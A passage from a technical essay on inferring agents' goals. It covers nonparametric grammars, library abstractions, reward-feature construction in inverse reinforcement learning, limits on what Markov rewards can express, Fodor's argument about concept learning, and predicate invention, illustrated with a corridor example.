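$$\frac{k + \alpha/K}{n + \alpha}.$$

As $K$ grows, $\alpha/K$ shrinks to zero, so the probability of a bin already in use approaches $k/(n+\alpha)$. The probability of each empty bin approaches zero, but if $m$ bins are in use, the other $K-m$ together have probability $(K-m)(\alpha/K)/(n+\alpha)$, which approaches $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$. When an observation lands in an empty bin, the model draws a subgoal from a base distribution $G$ to fill it. For the corridor, $G$ can be the grammar that generates random expressions from the eight primitives.

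With $\alpha = 1$, the closed-door fragment therefore has probability 6/11, the subgoal seen twice has 2/11, the two seen once have 1/11 each, and the remaining 1/11 goes to a fresh draw from $G$. This rule is called the Chinese restaurant process. Each observation is a customer who joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of customers already there, or sits at a new one with probability proportional to $\alpha$. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011), Jim Pitman and Lester Dubins chose the name because Chinese restaurants in San Francisco seemed to have infinite seating.

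The base grammar gives the four-token closed-door fragment a probability of $8^{-4}$, or 1 in 4,096, which is 12 bits. After ten observations, the fragment's probability is slightly above 6/11, or about 0.9 bits. Most of this gain comes early. When a second agent has the same subgoal as the first, the match could be reuse, with probability 1/2, or a fresh draw that happened to produce the same expression, with probability 1/2 × 1/4,096. The odds therefore favour reuse by 4,096 to 1 after only two agents, whereas compression needed a third.

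The order of the observations does not change their joint probability. If subgoals A, A and B arrive in that order, the probabilities of the seating choices are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and they are the same if the order is A, B, A. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. It lets an observer treat any agent as if it were the last to arrive, and the sampling algorithms for these grammars depend on it.

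The observer still has to choose $\alpha$. Teh explains in *Dirichlet Process* (2010) that the $n$th observation opens a new table with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+n-1)$, however many tables there are already, so the expected number of tables grows roughly as $\alpha \log(1+n/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the exact expectation is 2.9 tables after ten observations and 7.5 after a thousand, when the probability of a new one is 1/1,001. With $\alpha = 10$, the probability of a new subgoal would still be one half after ten observations.

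The Pitman–Yor process is a generalisation in which more varied data raise the reserve. It subtracts a discount between 0 and 1 from the count at each table and adds the total to the reserve. With a discount of 1/2 in the example, the closed-door fragment falls from 6/11 to 5.5/11, and the discounts from the four tables raise the reserve from 1/11 to 3/11. With a discount of 1, every observation opens a new table, so the model never reuses anything.

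### Storing whole and partial expressions

An ordinary probabilistic grammar makes each choice independently, so a subgoal that six agents share takes the same 12 bits to encode every time. Johnson, Griffiths and Goldwater (2006), in *Adaptor Grammars*, drop that independence by giving a category of the grammar, such as "word" or "subgoal", its own Chinese restaurant process. Whenever the grammar needs an item in that category, it either reuses a stored one, including its internal structure, or builds one with the rules and stores it.

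Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar in which a word is a stem followed by a suffix, and either part can be any string of letters. The first time the grammar generates "walking", it spells out "walk" and "ing", then stores the stem, the suffix and the whole word. It can then reuse "ing" in "jumping", spelling out only the new stem, and reuse "walk" in "walked". When "walking" occurs again, the grammar can retrieve the whole word, which adds one to the count for "walking" and nothing to the counts for its parts. The count for "ing" therefore depends more on how many different words contain it than on how often people use any one of them. In a grammar of goals, a hundred agents with an identical goal would make that goal much more probable, but together they would add only about one to the count for each of its subgoals.

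Johnson and colleagues ran a more elaborate version of this grammar on 170,015 verbs from the *Wall Street Journal*. Of the 116,129 verbs that begin with their stem, it divided 70 per cent correctly. Some of its mistakes were plausible. For example, it split "eased" into "eas" and "ed", and "eas" is also the start of "easing". The grammar found the stems and suffixes without examples of correct divisions, but the researchers had built in the assumption that words consist of stems and suffixes.

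An adaptor grammar can only store complete expressions. Suppose many agents fetch the key, do something different each time, and then get the coin. Their goals share `then(has-key, then(??, at-coin))`, where `??` is an open slot. The fragment grammars of O'Donnell and colleagues can store this partial expression. When the grammar builds a new item, it randomly either fills each slot and stores the contents or leaves the slot open. Each later use fills the open slots again.

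The researchers compare two sets of phrases to show when an open slot is worthwhile. If the data contain "a chef" three times, it is best to store the whole phrase, because one table accounts for all three uses. If the data contain "a chef", "a soup" and "a omelet", storing whole phrases takes three tables, while storing "a" followed by an open noun slot takes one. Inference therefore tends to store the parts that stay the same and leave open the parts that vary. Fragments are weaker than DreamCoder's abstractions because a fragment's slots are independent of each other. A DreamCoder abstraction could use one blank twice, as in "go to x, get the coin, return to x", but a fragment could not.

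O'Donnell and colleagues tested this account on 308 people, who listened to two-syllable nonsense sequences. Some groups heard one first syllable followed by many different second syllables, while others heard many first syllables followed by the same second syllable. Participants then chose between a sequence with a new first syllable and one with a new second syllable. A fragment grammar should favour the new syllable in the position that varied, because it will have stored the constant syllable with an open slot beside it. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with participants' choices over nine conditions. However, participants in every condition also leaned towards new first syllables. The model has no such bias, and a correlation is unaffected by a constant difference like this. The researchers suggest that English speakers may expect word endings to be the stable part.

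### Sharing subprograms between tasks

*Learning Programs* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2010) uses an adaptor grammar to infer several programs at once, each from a few examples. This is closer to goal inference, where an observer has to infer goal programs from behaviour. The programs are written in combinatory logic, a notation without variables in which every part of a program is itself a complete program. The model can therefore store any part by type and reuse it in programs for other tasks.

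One of their examples has two tasks. In the first, the inputs 3 and 2 give 2, and 7 and 4 give 4. In the second, 3 and 6 give 6, and 2 and 4 give 4. The shortest programs that fit are $x - y + 1$ for the first task and $y/2 + x$ for the second. The longer programs "smaller of the two inputs" and "larger of the two inputs" also fit. The arithmetic pair has a joint log-probability of –46.76, against –54.96 for the comparison pair. But the comparison programs differ in only one symbol, `<` or `>`. After the algorithm refactors them to share everything else, their joint log-probability rises to –35.96, while refactoring the arithmetic pair raises it only to –42.89. The comparison pair is therefore the simpler explanation of both tasks together.

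The researchers then tested three priors on 24 text-editing tasks, such as inserting a word at a certain kind of position. The table shows the average test error for each prior, in per cent.

| Examples per task | All candidate programs equally likely | Adaptor grammar, each task separately | Adaptor grammar, shared between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.6 | 25.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 9.5 |
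| 4 | 7.0 | 20.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 12.1 | 3.4 |

Applied to one task at a time, the grammar did worse than a uniform prior because it penalised long programs too heavily. Sharing it across tasks more than made up for this when examples were scarce. With two examples per task, the shared prior's error was 5.7 points lower than the uniform prior's, but with five examples the shared prior did slightly worse. Observers who infer goals often have only one or two demonstrations, and the researchers did not test tasks with only one example.

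The experiment tested how well the prior chooses between programs, not whether it can find them. Programs that fail to reproduce the examples have zero probability, and the correct programs are scattered among them, so a sampler that makes small changes cannot cross from one correct program to another. Liang and colleagues therefore wrote rules that supplied candidate programs for each task, and their sampler could only switch between these candidates and refactor them.

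### One library or a distribution over libraries

DreamCoder chooses the one library that minimises a description length, whereas a nonparametric grammar gives a probability to each combination of a library and a way of using it to write the observed programs. In the corridor example, one possible library stores `and(at-door, not(door-open))` whole, another stores the frame `and(??, not(??))`, and a third stores both. An observer can average predictions over all three, so a mistaken early choice does less harm. The two approaches converge as $\alpha$ and the discount approach zero. Liang and colleagues show that their prior then puts all its probability on the sets of programs with the fewest distinct parts.

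Adding a restaurant process to a grammar makes inference harder. Fast algorithms for ordinary grammars work out the probability of each part of an expression once and combine the results. They no longer apply, because each choice now changes the probability of every later choice in the same category. Johnson and colleagues cannot calculate the posterior exactly, so they sample from it. Their algorithm removes one string's analysis, holds the remaining counts fixed to get an ordinary grammar, and draws a new analysis from that grammar. It then accepts or rejects the new analysis in a way that corrects for holding the counts fixed. The ordinary grammar is a close approximation, and the algorithm rejects fewer than 1 per cent of proposals.

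The algorithm has to repeat this many times. Liang and colleagues made 1,000 passes through their 24 tasks, and O'Donnell and colleagues made 10,000 through each set of nonsense sequences. By comparison, Stitch finds an abstraction for 250 long programs in seconds or minutes. People also lose some of the advantage of a distribution when they want to read the result. For example, O'Donnell and colleagues counted the separate choices required by each of 78,838 transcribed telephone sentences. They took the counts from the last of 75 passes, which gives one library among the many the sampler could have visited.

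### Building reward features

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of features supplied by the designers, and infer only the weights. This can fail even when the designers have thought of everything relevant. Suppose the corridor's features are `at-door` and `door-open`, and the agent wants to stand at the closed door and nowhere else. Being at the closed door should earn 1, so `at-door` must have weight 1. Being elsewhere with the door open should earn 0, so `door-open` must have weight 0. But then being at the open door also earns 1. No pair of weights gives the right rewards, so the designers would need a third feature, "at the door and the door is not open".

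Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build such conjunctions automatically from a large collection of simple features. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do the same with a prior that does not fix the number of conjunctions in advance. They call the designers' features atomic and the conjunctions composite.

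Their prior is the Indian buffet process, a relative of the Chinese restaurant process in which each customer can take several dishes instead of sitting at one table. The customers are atomic features and the dishes are conjunctions of those features. The $m$th atomic feature joins an existing conjunction with probability equal to the number of atomic features already in it, divided by $m$. It also starts an average of $\alpha/m$ new conjunctions. Each atomic feature in a conjunction is then negated with probability 1/2.

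We can work this out for the five state descriptions in the corridor, taken in the order `at-key`, `has-key`, `at-door`, `door-open`, `at-coin`, with $\alpha = 1$. On average, `at-door` starts a third of a conjunction. `door-open` joins such a conjunction with probability 1/4, and `at-coin` stays out of it with probability 3/5. The chance that `at-door` is plain and `door-open` is negated is 1/4. Multiplying these together, the model expects 1/80 of a closed-door conjunction before seeing any behaviour, out of about 2.3 conjunctions in total. (Choi and Kim also have a switch for each atomic feature that can exclude it from all conjunctions, which this calculation ignores.)

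The likelihood has the same form as in the first section, except that the most reward the agent can expect after an action replaces the cost of the path. The sampler then cycles through small changes: switching atomic features on and off, flipping negations, moving atomic features in and out of conjunctions, adjusting the weights, and occasionally proposing a new conjunction with a random weight. It always accepts a new conjunction that makes the observed behaviour more probable, and it accepts one that makes the behaviour half as probable half the time. Inference is slower than for strings of text because testing a new reward function requires working out the best course of action under it.

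The first test used a grid of 32 by 32 squares scattered with coloured objects. The atomic features had the form "the nearest object of this colour is less than $j$ squares away". The true reward was 1 within three squares of the first colour and within two of the second, –2 within three squares of the first but not within two of the second, and 0 elsewhere. Choi and Kim's method found both conjunctions, with weights of 8.61 and –11.53. It also found a second version of the penalty, with an unnecessary condition about a third colour, and a fourth feature with a weight close to zero. The method of Levine and colleagues built 21 features and produced worse policies. A third method, which represents the reward without explicit features, did about as well as Choi and Kim's when the demonstrations were perfect and worse when they contained random errors.

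In the second test, a simulated driver liked speed but slowed down near police vehicles. The method again did better than Levine and colleagues' method, though slightly worse than the one without explicit features. In both tests, the researchers had written the true reward using the atomic features they gave the method. The results show that it can find the right combination among a great many, but not what happens when a needed feature is missing.

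The third test used 500 real trips by ten taxis in San Francisco. The destination of each trip was known, and the method had to learn what drivers prefer along the way. The atomic features described road type, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way streets and the angle of each turn. Choi and Kim's method predicted 86.3 per cent of turns and 48.7 per cent of routes by distance. The best method that used only the atomic features achieved 85.0 and 46.9 per cent, and taking the shortest path achieved 77.1 and 32.9. According to the learned features, which make sense, drivers avoid hard left turns most of all, and they avoid turning on a highway except for the gentle right turn to an exit. But the conjunctions improved predictions by less than two percentage points, which suggests that the atomic features already captured most of what the method could learn from these data.

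Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, instead put a nonparametric prior on the number of goals. They drop the assumption that one reward function explains all the behaviour and let the data determine how many reward functions there are, but this adds nothing to the features in which each goal is written. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, explain behaviour by a set of subgoals, so their model can follow an agent whose intentions change over time. They report that classical methods fail in this case.

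### What counts as new

All of these models reserve probability for something new, but the base distribution determines what that can be. After $n$ observations, $k$ of them equal to $g$, the probability that the next one is $g$ is

$$\frac{k + \alpha\,G(g)}{n + \alpha}.$$

The three-token subgoal `and(has-key, at-coin)` does not occur among the ten in the corridor example, but the base grammar gives it a probability of 1/512. Its probability for the eleventh agent is therefore 1/11 × 1/512, or 1 in 5,632, and enough evidence can raise it. "Reach the right wall" has $k = 0$ because nobody can record it in this language, and $G(g) = 0$ because the grammar never produces it. Its probability is zero for every value of $\alpha$, and Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability from zero.

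An adaptor grammar can change the probabilities of expressions, but it can't add expressions that its rules don't already allow. This follows from how Johnson and colleagues define an adaptor, as something that takes a distribution and returns other distributions with the same support, which is the set of items with positive probability. They point out that their grammars can still define distributions that no ordinary probabilistic grammar can. Fragment grammars have the same limit, because filling the open slots of a stored fragment yields an expression that the rules could have built from scratch.

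Choi and Kim's model can form at most $3^M$ conjunctions from $M$ atomic features, because each feature can be present, negated or absent. The simulated highway had 31 atomic features, covering speed, lane and distance to four kinds of vehicle, which gives about 600 trillion combinations. None of them includes the weather. If a driver slowed down only in rain, the sampler could keep proposing new conjunctions indefinitely, but they would all be about speeds, lanes and nearby vehicles.

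The reserve in the corridor is 1/11 of the probability, and the base grammar has already divided all of it among expressions made of the eight primitives. Unlike a catch-all, the reserve therefore doesn't include the right wall.

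## Can a learned abstraction express a goal the starting language could not?

A nonparametric grammar gives "reach the right wall" a probability of zero, no matter how much behaviour from the corridor it is given. Compression does no better, because it builds its abstractions from the same eight primitives. Libraries do help, though, as DreamCoder's improvement on text editing showed. These results are compatible because a goal language can grow in three ways.

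A language's expressive power grows if it can express a new goal, and its reach grows if a search with the same budget finds goals that it used to miss. Prior weight is the share of prior probability that the language gives to a goal, and it can grow for some goals only by shrinking for others. The three often change together, but they don't have to. A faster computer extends reach without changing the other two. An observer who compares five listed goals already has all of them within reach, so a new prior changes only their weights. If the designers added a primitive for the right wall, the corridor language would gain expressive power, but a search might still miss a twenty-token goal that used it.

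### Replacing an abstraction by its definition

Any goal program that uses learned abstractions can be rewritten in the starting language. Each abstraction stands for a piece of code made from symbols that were in the library before it, so we can take the program's most recently learned abstraction and replace it with its definition wherever it occurs. If the abstraction has blanks, as `and(x, not(y))` does, we fill them with the program's own expressions. The new program gives the same result on all behaviour, because an abstraction is equivalent to its definition, and it uses only symbols older than the one removed. Since the library contains finitely many abstractions, repeating this step eventually removes them all.

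So the starting language could already state every goal that the enlarged language can. Logicians call such an enlargement a definitional extension. The proof requires each definition to use only older symbols, so a definition that referred to itself would need separate treatment. DreamCoder's abstractions meet this requirement, and any recursion they use comes from the starting language.

The proof doesn't limit the length of the translated program. Suppose the library contains `at-closed-door`, which stands for a four-token fragment, and we add ten more abstractions, each defined as `then(p, p)`, where `p` is the previous abstraction. Each definition takes three tokens. The tenth abstraction is a single token, but it expands to 1,024 copies of the fragment joined by 1,023 uses of `then`, or 5,119 tokens of the starting language. That language could already express the program, but a blind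 search would have practically no chance of finding it.

### Two walks that the corridor language cannot tell apart

The eight primitives cannot express "reach the right wall". Suppose the coin is in cell 1, and the agent has picked up the key and opened the door. When the agent stands in cell 10, against the right wall, `has-key` and `door-open` are true, while `at-key`, `at-door` and `at-coin` are false. All five values are the same when it stands in cell 8, with nothing around it. A program that uses only `and` and `not` computes its result from those values, so it must give the same result in both cells, but "at the right wall" should be true in cell 10 and false in cell 8.

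The operator `then` depends on the order of events, so a program that uses it might still distinguish an agent that goes to the wall from one that doesn't. To rule this out, we first define when a program holds on a stretch of a walk. A state description holds on a stretch if it is true in the last state. The operators `and` and `not` have their usual meanings, and `then(x, y)` holds on a stretch if we can cut it in two so that `x` holds on the earlier part and `y` on the later part.

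Now compare two walks, both starting in cell 2 with the coin in cell 1. One agent goes straight to cell 10. The other goes to cell 9 and then steps back to cell 8. Both walks have eight steps, and after each step the five truth values in one walk match those in the other. Every program therefore gives the same result on both:

- A program with one token depends only on the truth values in the last state, and these match.
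- If `x` and `y` each give matching results on every pair of corresponding stretches, then so do `and(x, y)` and `not(x)`.
- If a cut makes `then(x, y)` hold in one walk, a cut at the same step makes it hold in the other.

Every longer program comes from shorter ones in one of these ways, so no program accepts the walk to the wall and rejects the other. By the replacement argument, no abstraction does either.

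Counting steps with nested uses of `then` doesn't distinguish the two walks, because they have the same number of steps. It could locate the wall for an agent that never turns round, because such an agent always reaches the wall a fixed number of steps after opening the door. A better programming language wouldn't distinguish the walks either, because the proof assumes only that the three operators' results depend on nothing but the truth values. If the designers replaced the operators with all of Python and passed in the same five values at each step, cells 8 and 10 would still look the same.

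We can also limit how many goals the language can express about a single state. Five true-or-false descriptions have 32 combinations, so they can define at most $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) different goals. There are infinitely many programs, but most express the same goals as shorter ones. Abstractions add programs without increasing the number of goals the language can express.

The language can express the goal as long as the coin stays against the right wall, because `at-coin` is then true exactly when the agent is at the wall. It has no expression that stays correct when the coin moves. Whether a language can state a goal thus depends on the environments in which the statement has to be correct, and a designer who looked only at the training levels would not notice that anything was missing.

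### What an abstraction does change

One of the ten goals in the corridor was `then(has-key, then(and(at-door, not(door-open)), at-coin))`. It has eight tokens and is one of $8^8 = 16{,}777{,}216$ strings of that length. With `at-closed-door` in the library, the goal becomes `then(has-key, then(at-closed-door, at-coin))`, which has five tokens and is one of $9^5 = 59{,}049$ strings of that length. A search that tries a thousand strings a second, shortest first, could need more than five hours to find the goal in the starting language, but about a minute in the enlarged language.

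Most of these strings are not valid programs, because `and` needs two expressions after it and `at-coin` needs none. If the search builds only valid programs, there are 211,055 of eight tokens in the starting language and 2,166 of five tokens in the enlarged one, so the reduction is about 97-fold instead of 284-fold.

The ninth symbol makes the search for other goals harder. With eight symbols, there are 299,592 strings of up to six tokens, and a budget of 500,000 covers them all. With nine symbols, there are 597,870, so the same budget no longer covers every string. The search may then miss a goal that it used to find, although adding an abstraction never removes a goal from the language. The abstraction also shifts prior weight from other goals to those that contain the fragment.

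DreamCoder's list sorting shows how much learning can extend a system's reach. After six rounds of learning, the system found a sorting program with five function calls in less than ten minutes of search. Ellis and colleagues then used the replacement procedure described above to rewrite it with only the initial primitives, which took 32 function calls. They estimate that finding this longer program by blind search would take more than $10^{72}$ years. They state that equivalent programs could in principle be written in the starting language, so none of the improvement comes from expressive power.

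Reach also depends on the search method, which is why Stitch's unnamed abstractions could make programs shorter and still hinder LILO's language model.

### Limits of vocabulary and limits of combination

The corridor language lacks the vocabulary to state the right-wall goal. A language can also have the vocabulary it needs but be unable to state a goal because its rules for combining terms are too limited. The best-studied case is the reward functions of reinforcement learning. The standard kind, called a Markov reward function, depends only on the current state and action. It can single out any cell of the corridor, so a reward of 1 in cell 10 and 0 elsewhere expresses "reach the right wall", but rewards from different times combine only by addition.

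Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed what this restriction excludes. Their simplest kind of task divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the same expected total reward from the starting state and every other policy earns less. The other two kinds of task rank policies or trajectories. For each kind, they prove that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward function expresses.

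Their example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. No reward function can express this task, for the same reason as with the two junctions in the first section, where the acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair always had equal totals. Changing the discount or the way actions lead from state to state doesn't help. The original theorem is only that some environments have inexpressible tasks. Abel and Ho informally restate it as if every finite environment had one, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, a reward function can make either action best, or both, and there is nothing else to express.

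These tasks can be as simple as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, an example Abel and colleagues mention. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why no Markov reward function can express this task when policies have to be optimal in every state. Under any such function, the optimal policies are all those that choose only among the best actions in each state. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then so is any policy that goes left in some cells and up in others. On a three-by-three grid, a reward function that made all four one-direction policies optimal would make all $4^9 = 262{,}144$ policies optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward function makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

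Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the proportion without one rose as the policies in a set became less alike. The researchers caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose. They also give an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. A similar check for the corridor would look for two walks that have the same truth values but that a goal treats differently. Both checks need someone to supply the goal, so they can confirm a suspected gap but can't find one that nobody has thought of.

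Designers can get round the limit by adding information to the state, such as the first turn in the two-junction example, or by changing how rewards combine. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a simple procedure for constructing states resolves one of the counterexamples. Letting the reward depend on the whole history is computationally demanding, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) gives each step a reward of several numbers instead of one. He proves that, apart from degenerate cases, every set of deterministic policies has a reward of this kind that characterises it.

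Adding operators for time also changes the rules. Abel and Ho list temporal logic and reward-producing programs among the goal languages that can express more than Markov reward. The corridor's `then` is such an operator. With primitives for having just turned left and having just turned right, the language could state "turn the same way at both junctions". It still could not express "the right wall", which a reward function over positions can, so neither language can express everything the other can.

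Abstractions can't remove either kind of limit, because they combine the existing vocabulary using the existing rules. An observer could build a large library of reward functions on the corridor's states by adding them, scaling them and switching between them from state to state. Each result would still assign one number to each state and action, so the theorem would apply to it.

### Fodor's argument

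The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion about human minds in 1975. He believed that people think in an internal language, and he asked how anyone could learn a new concept in it. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) traces three versions of his argument and the replies to it.

Fodor based his model of learning on experiments in which people see shapes and work out a made-up category, such as "dax" for anything small or red. To learn this category, a person has to form the hypothesis "daxes are the things that are small or red" and test it against examples. But anyone who can form that hypothesis can already express the concept, so the examples only show which available concept "dax" names. Fodor called this the fixation of belief and denied that it was concept learning.

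If the concept is a combination of known ones, the learner could already express it, as the replacement argument shows for abstractions. If it is a new primitive, no hypothesis in the learner's language has its content, so there is nothing for the evidence to confirm. The right wall in the corridor is an example of the second case. Fodor concluded that nobody can learn a language more expressive than the one they already have.

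In a stronger version of the argument from 1981, Fodor claimed that most concepts with a word of their own, even "carburettor", cannot be defined in terms of others and so must be innate, though he said he was not convinced himself. In 2008, he extended the argument to combinations of concepts. To test whether a word means "green or triangular", he argued, a learner must already be able to think of things as green or triangular, and therefore already has the concept. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, calls this reasoning "Fodor's Circle".

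Fodor accepted that a mind could gain a new concept through brain surgery or a bump on the head, but he would not call that learning, because no evidence supports the result. His argument therefore leaves open whether a language could gain a primitive by some route other than testing hypotheses stated in that language. For goal inference, that question matters more than whether the new primitive was "learned" in Fodor's sense.

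### Which kind of growth the replies defend

Rule and Piantadosi agree that learning doesn't add expressive power, but they think this is because there is none left to add. They argue that human minds are Turing-universal, meaning that with unlimited time and memory they could carry out every possible computation. They base this partly on the fact that people can understand and use provably universal formalisms, such as the lambda calculus. If concepts are computations, such a mind could already express all of them, so it makes no sense to ask how learning could add another.

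This may be right about minds, but it doesn't settle the question for goal languages. Python is universal too, and its programs could not distinguish cells 8 and 10. Rule and Piantadosi are discussing people, who can see walls. The designers of a goal language decide both what information its programs receive and how the programs may combine it, and universality removes only the limits on combination.

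They then consider a mind with limited resources, such as one that can combine at most five symbols at once. It cannot express a concept that needs six symbols unless it has already named two groups of three, in which case it can combine the two names. An observer with the same limit could not write the eight-token goal in the corridor, but could write it with `at-closed-door`, which shortens it to five tokens. Rule and Piantadosi describe this as an increase in the expressive power of a bounded mind and cite DreamCoder and Stitch as working models. In the terms used here, it is a gain in reach, because a learner without the limit could have expressed the concept from the start. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* similarly describes people as reasoners who can consider few options at a time but build new ideas out of earlier ones.

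Fodor granted nearly the same point in 1975 when discussing how a natural language helps people think, but he set it aside because he was interested in minds without practical limits. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether to call what happens learning a concept. Since every real observer has limited resources, Rule and Piantadosi have the stronger argument for any goal that the starting language can state.

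They also argue that having a concept is a matter of degree, and propose measuring it with information theory. Picking one hypothesis out of a very large space takes a lot of information, even if the space already contained it. In the corridor, the abstraction saved about eight bits in specifying the eight-token goal. On this view, someone can learn a concept by reducing the information needed to specify it, which increases its prior weight.

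Deigan's reply concerns learners that generate hypotheses at random, as the samplers for nonparametric grammars do. Such a learner may produce a hypothesis once and then not again for a very long time. Deigan argues that the hypothesis isn't really available to the learner until the learner has drawn and labeled it. This argument supports a gain in which hypotheses a learner can reach, and only for learners that rely on chance.

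The developmental psychologist Susan Carey defends the stronger claim that learning can add expressive power. Her main example is how children acquire number concepts. They first memorise the number words as a meaningless list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* describes how a child of about thirty months will hand over one fish when asked for one, and several when asked for any larger number. Children later connect the words up to four with collections of the right size, then notice that each next word means one more and extend this to the whole list. In this process, which Carey calls Quinian bootstrapping, a new concept begins as a symbol that learners relate to other symbols before they know what it stands for.

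The replacement argument fails for an empty symbol, because there is no definition to replace it with. But something still has to determine when the symbol applies. The philosopher Georges Rey objects that children could already express the number concepts and only had to start using them. Carey replies that if everything a mind could ever come to express counts as already possessed, Rey's claim is "unproblematic, but empty". Rule and Piantadosi think whether children could already express these concepts depends on which analogies they can draw, which Carey doesn't specify. In Piantadosi's models of counting, the learner searches for number concepts among the expressions of a formal language. If children learn that way, bootstrapping helps them reach concepts they could already express.

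In 1953, Evert Beth proved that if a first-order theory completely fixes the meaning of a new symbol in terms of the old ones, then the old ones can define it explicitly. An empty symbol can therefore add expressive power only if part of its meaning comes from something other than its relations to the old vocabulary, at least in languages where a theorem like Beth's holds.

Daniel Weiskopf's 2008 reply describes one way this might happen. Someone who has no concept of a sandwich could still think of one as "the thing I had for lunch". If they introduce a new symbol for that kind of thing, the symbol will still mean sandwiches when tomorrow's lunch is pizza. Weiskopf claims that this adds expressive power, because being a sandwich is a different property from being what one had for lunch. In the corridor, an observer could likewise use "the place where the coin always was" during training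 to introduce a symbol for the end of the corridor, and the symbol would still refer to that place after the coin moved to cell 1. But to tell whether an agent was there, the observer would need to see its position as well as the five truth values.

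## Where can a new primitive come from, if not from the old ones?

We can replace an ordinary abstraction with its definition, so it doesn't let the corridor language state a new goal. Replacement fails if a symbol's definition refers to itself, because each replacement brings the symbol back. It also fails if the symbol stands for something the old vocabulary doesn't record, such as the agent's position in the corridor. Predicate invention, which adds a new property or relation to a language, can produce either kind of symbol. Logic programmers have studied the first kind since the 1980s, and roboticists have recently made the second practical by defining new predicates over camera images.

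### New predicates in logic programs

Inductive logic programming learns rules of the form "this fact holds if these other facts hold" from examples. The system looks for rules that derive every fact on a list of true examples and none on a list of false ones. In the early 1990s, Irene Stahl asked in *Predicate Invention in ILP* when such a system needs a predicate that nobody gave it. It never needs one when there are finitely many examples, because the list of true examples is itself a correct theory. The question is interesting only when finitely many rules have to capture infinitely many facts.

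Multiplication is a case where the system does need a new predicate. Suppose the examples are all the true statements of the form "x times y is z", and the system can use only the predicate `multiply`, the number 0 and the function that adds one. Stahl, in *On the Utility of Predicate Invention in Inductive Logic Programming*, notes that learning fails in this vocabulary and succeeds only with a new predicate for addition. The rules for multiplication are then "0 times y is 0" and "if x times y is w, and w plus y is z, then x + 1 times y is z". One of the rules for addition is "if x plus y is z, then x + 1 plus y is z + 1". This rule defines addition in terms of itself, so replacing the addition in the multiplication rule with its definition always leaves another addition.

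The predicate `parent`, by contrast, can be eliminated. Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2015) describe a system that is given examples of ancestors but only has facts about fathers and mothers, so it invents `parent` while learning a recursive definition of `ancestor`. Since a parent is a father or a mother, we can instead write out both cases wherever `parent` occurs. This gives four rules, the same number as the version with `parent`, which has two for `ancestor` and two for `parent`. More generally, Stahl points out that we can eliminate any new predicate whose definition isn't recursive, so only recursive ones can be necessary.

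Stephen Kleene's 1952 theorem, as Stahl presents it, is that any set of first-order formulas that a computer could list, even an infinite one, follows from a finite theory with additional predicates. William Craig and Robert Vaught strengthened the result in 1958. Kleene's proof shows how to construct the predicates, but the method is impractical and adds them even when they aren't needed.

Recursion can make the corridor language more expressive. Without it, the language cannot state the goal "visit the door an even number of times", because `and`, `not` and `then` cannot count in twos. This follows from a theorem that Robert McNaughton and Seymour Papert published in 1971. A recursive predicate can express the goal: the number of visits is even if there were none, or if there were two and then an even number of others. But the new predicate computes its result from the same five truth values,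 so it cannot distinguish the walk to the right wall from the walk that ends in cell 8. Kleene's theorem has the same limit. The facts that the finite theory has to capture are all in the old vocabulary, so if that vocabulary describes two situations identically, the theorem cannot distinguish them.

Stahl proves that in a language with no functions, only a fixed set of named things, inventing predicates, even recursive ones, never makes a failed learning task solvable. This result doesn't cover generalization to new cases. In one of her examples, a system can learn the male ancestors in a known family without inventing a predicate, but its rules may make no predictions about other people. It might need to invent a recursive `ancestor` to cover them. Goal inference has the same problem when a goal program fits every training level but fails in a new one.

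Stahl also proves that no algorithm can determine, in general, whether a system needs a new predicate. The systems of the time therefore relied on rules of thumb. Some introduced a predicate whenever it made the theory shorter, much as library learning does. Others introduced one only after a failure. One of these, DBC, started from a rule that covered too much, such as "birds fly" when the examples include penguins, and added an unnamed condition to it. It then tried to learn a definition of the condition, using the cases where the rule was right as true examples and the cases where it was wrong as false ones. That definition might need another new predicate, and so on without end. DBC stopped when a new predicate had the same examples as the rule it was meant to repair, because then only the name had changed.

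### Predicates that read raw data

Robot planners use predicates to describe what each skill requires and what it changes. Pouring from a teapot into a mug, for example, requires `holding(teapot)` and makes `full(mug)` true. Engineers used to write these descriptions by hand. In recent systems, a predicate is a label with a classifier that takes the raw state, such as a camera image, and returns true or false.

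A classifier can use information that the old predicates don't capture. Pictures of the agent in cells 8 and 10 differ, so a classifier for "at the right wall" could distinguish the two walks, which no program in the corridor language can do.

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with no predicates. Its robot can run a set of skills but has no information about when they work or what they do, and it can observe only whether each attempt succeeded. The system repeatedly collects data, invents predicates, and learns a description of each skill.

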